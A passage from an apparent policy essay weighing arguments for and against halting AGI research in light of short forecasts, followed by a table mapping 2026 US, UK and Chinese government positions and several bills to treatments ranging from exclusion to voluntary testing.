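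People who want to exclude AGI research can argue that the forecasts leave too little time for milder measures. If safety research needs decades, as Scher and colleagues fear, and AGI is a year or two away, only a halt can provide that time. The forecasts also make it much harder to dismiss the danger as speculation about the distant future, which was the main reason governments gave for ignoring it in 2016. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it does not show that a slowdown is impossible.

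Opponents of exclusion can cite the same dates in their favour. A country that withdraws now has no time to rebuild its expertise before it needs to test these systems or negotiate about them. Negotiating a treaty with inspections might take longer than developing AGI. A country that abstains alone also achieves less, because the 18-day delay in the earlier example shrinks to less than four days if AGI is one year away instead of five.

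The shorter delay matters less than it seems, because the drawbacks of stopping shrink along with the benefits. The point about expertise is stronger, but it is a reason to hire testers and safety researchers immediately and only a weak reason to fund new capability grants. A ministry that announces a three-year research programme in early 2027 will get its final results in 2030, well after the dates in these forecasts.

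### Where governments stood in December

The six treatments in the first section only loosely fit the decisions of 2026, because the American and British governments relied on voluntary measures and avoided commitments on AGI. China's entry is based on its five-year plan of March 2026, which runs to 2030.

| Government or proposal | What it did or would do | Nearest treatment |
|---|---|---|
| US executive branch | Promoted all AI under the name "super intelligence"; sought voluntary access and audits | Silence on AGI, with voluntary conditions on frontier work |
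| Three proposals in Congress | Evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones | Research under conditions |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Ban superintelligence, pause development and watch for precursors | Exclusion as dangerous |
| UK government | Paid for testing and defences; refused to back a ban; supported advanced AI | Study of the risks, without withholding support from capability research |
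| Sobel's bill | Prohibit superintelligence in Britain | Exclusion as dangerous, but only above the level of AGI |
| China | Kept "exploring" paths to general AI as an aim | Adoption as an aim, in cautious terms |
| Countries that signed the Paris Call | Promised some outside testing and shared alerts | Research under voluntary conditions |

The dangers of AI were almost absent from the first national strategies, but by the end of 2026 they were central to the debate in both Washington and London. The two governments cited them as a reason to test models and strengthen computer systems, and did not restrict research.
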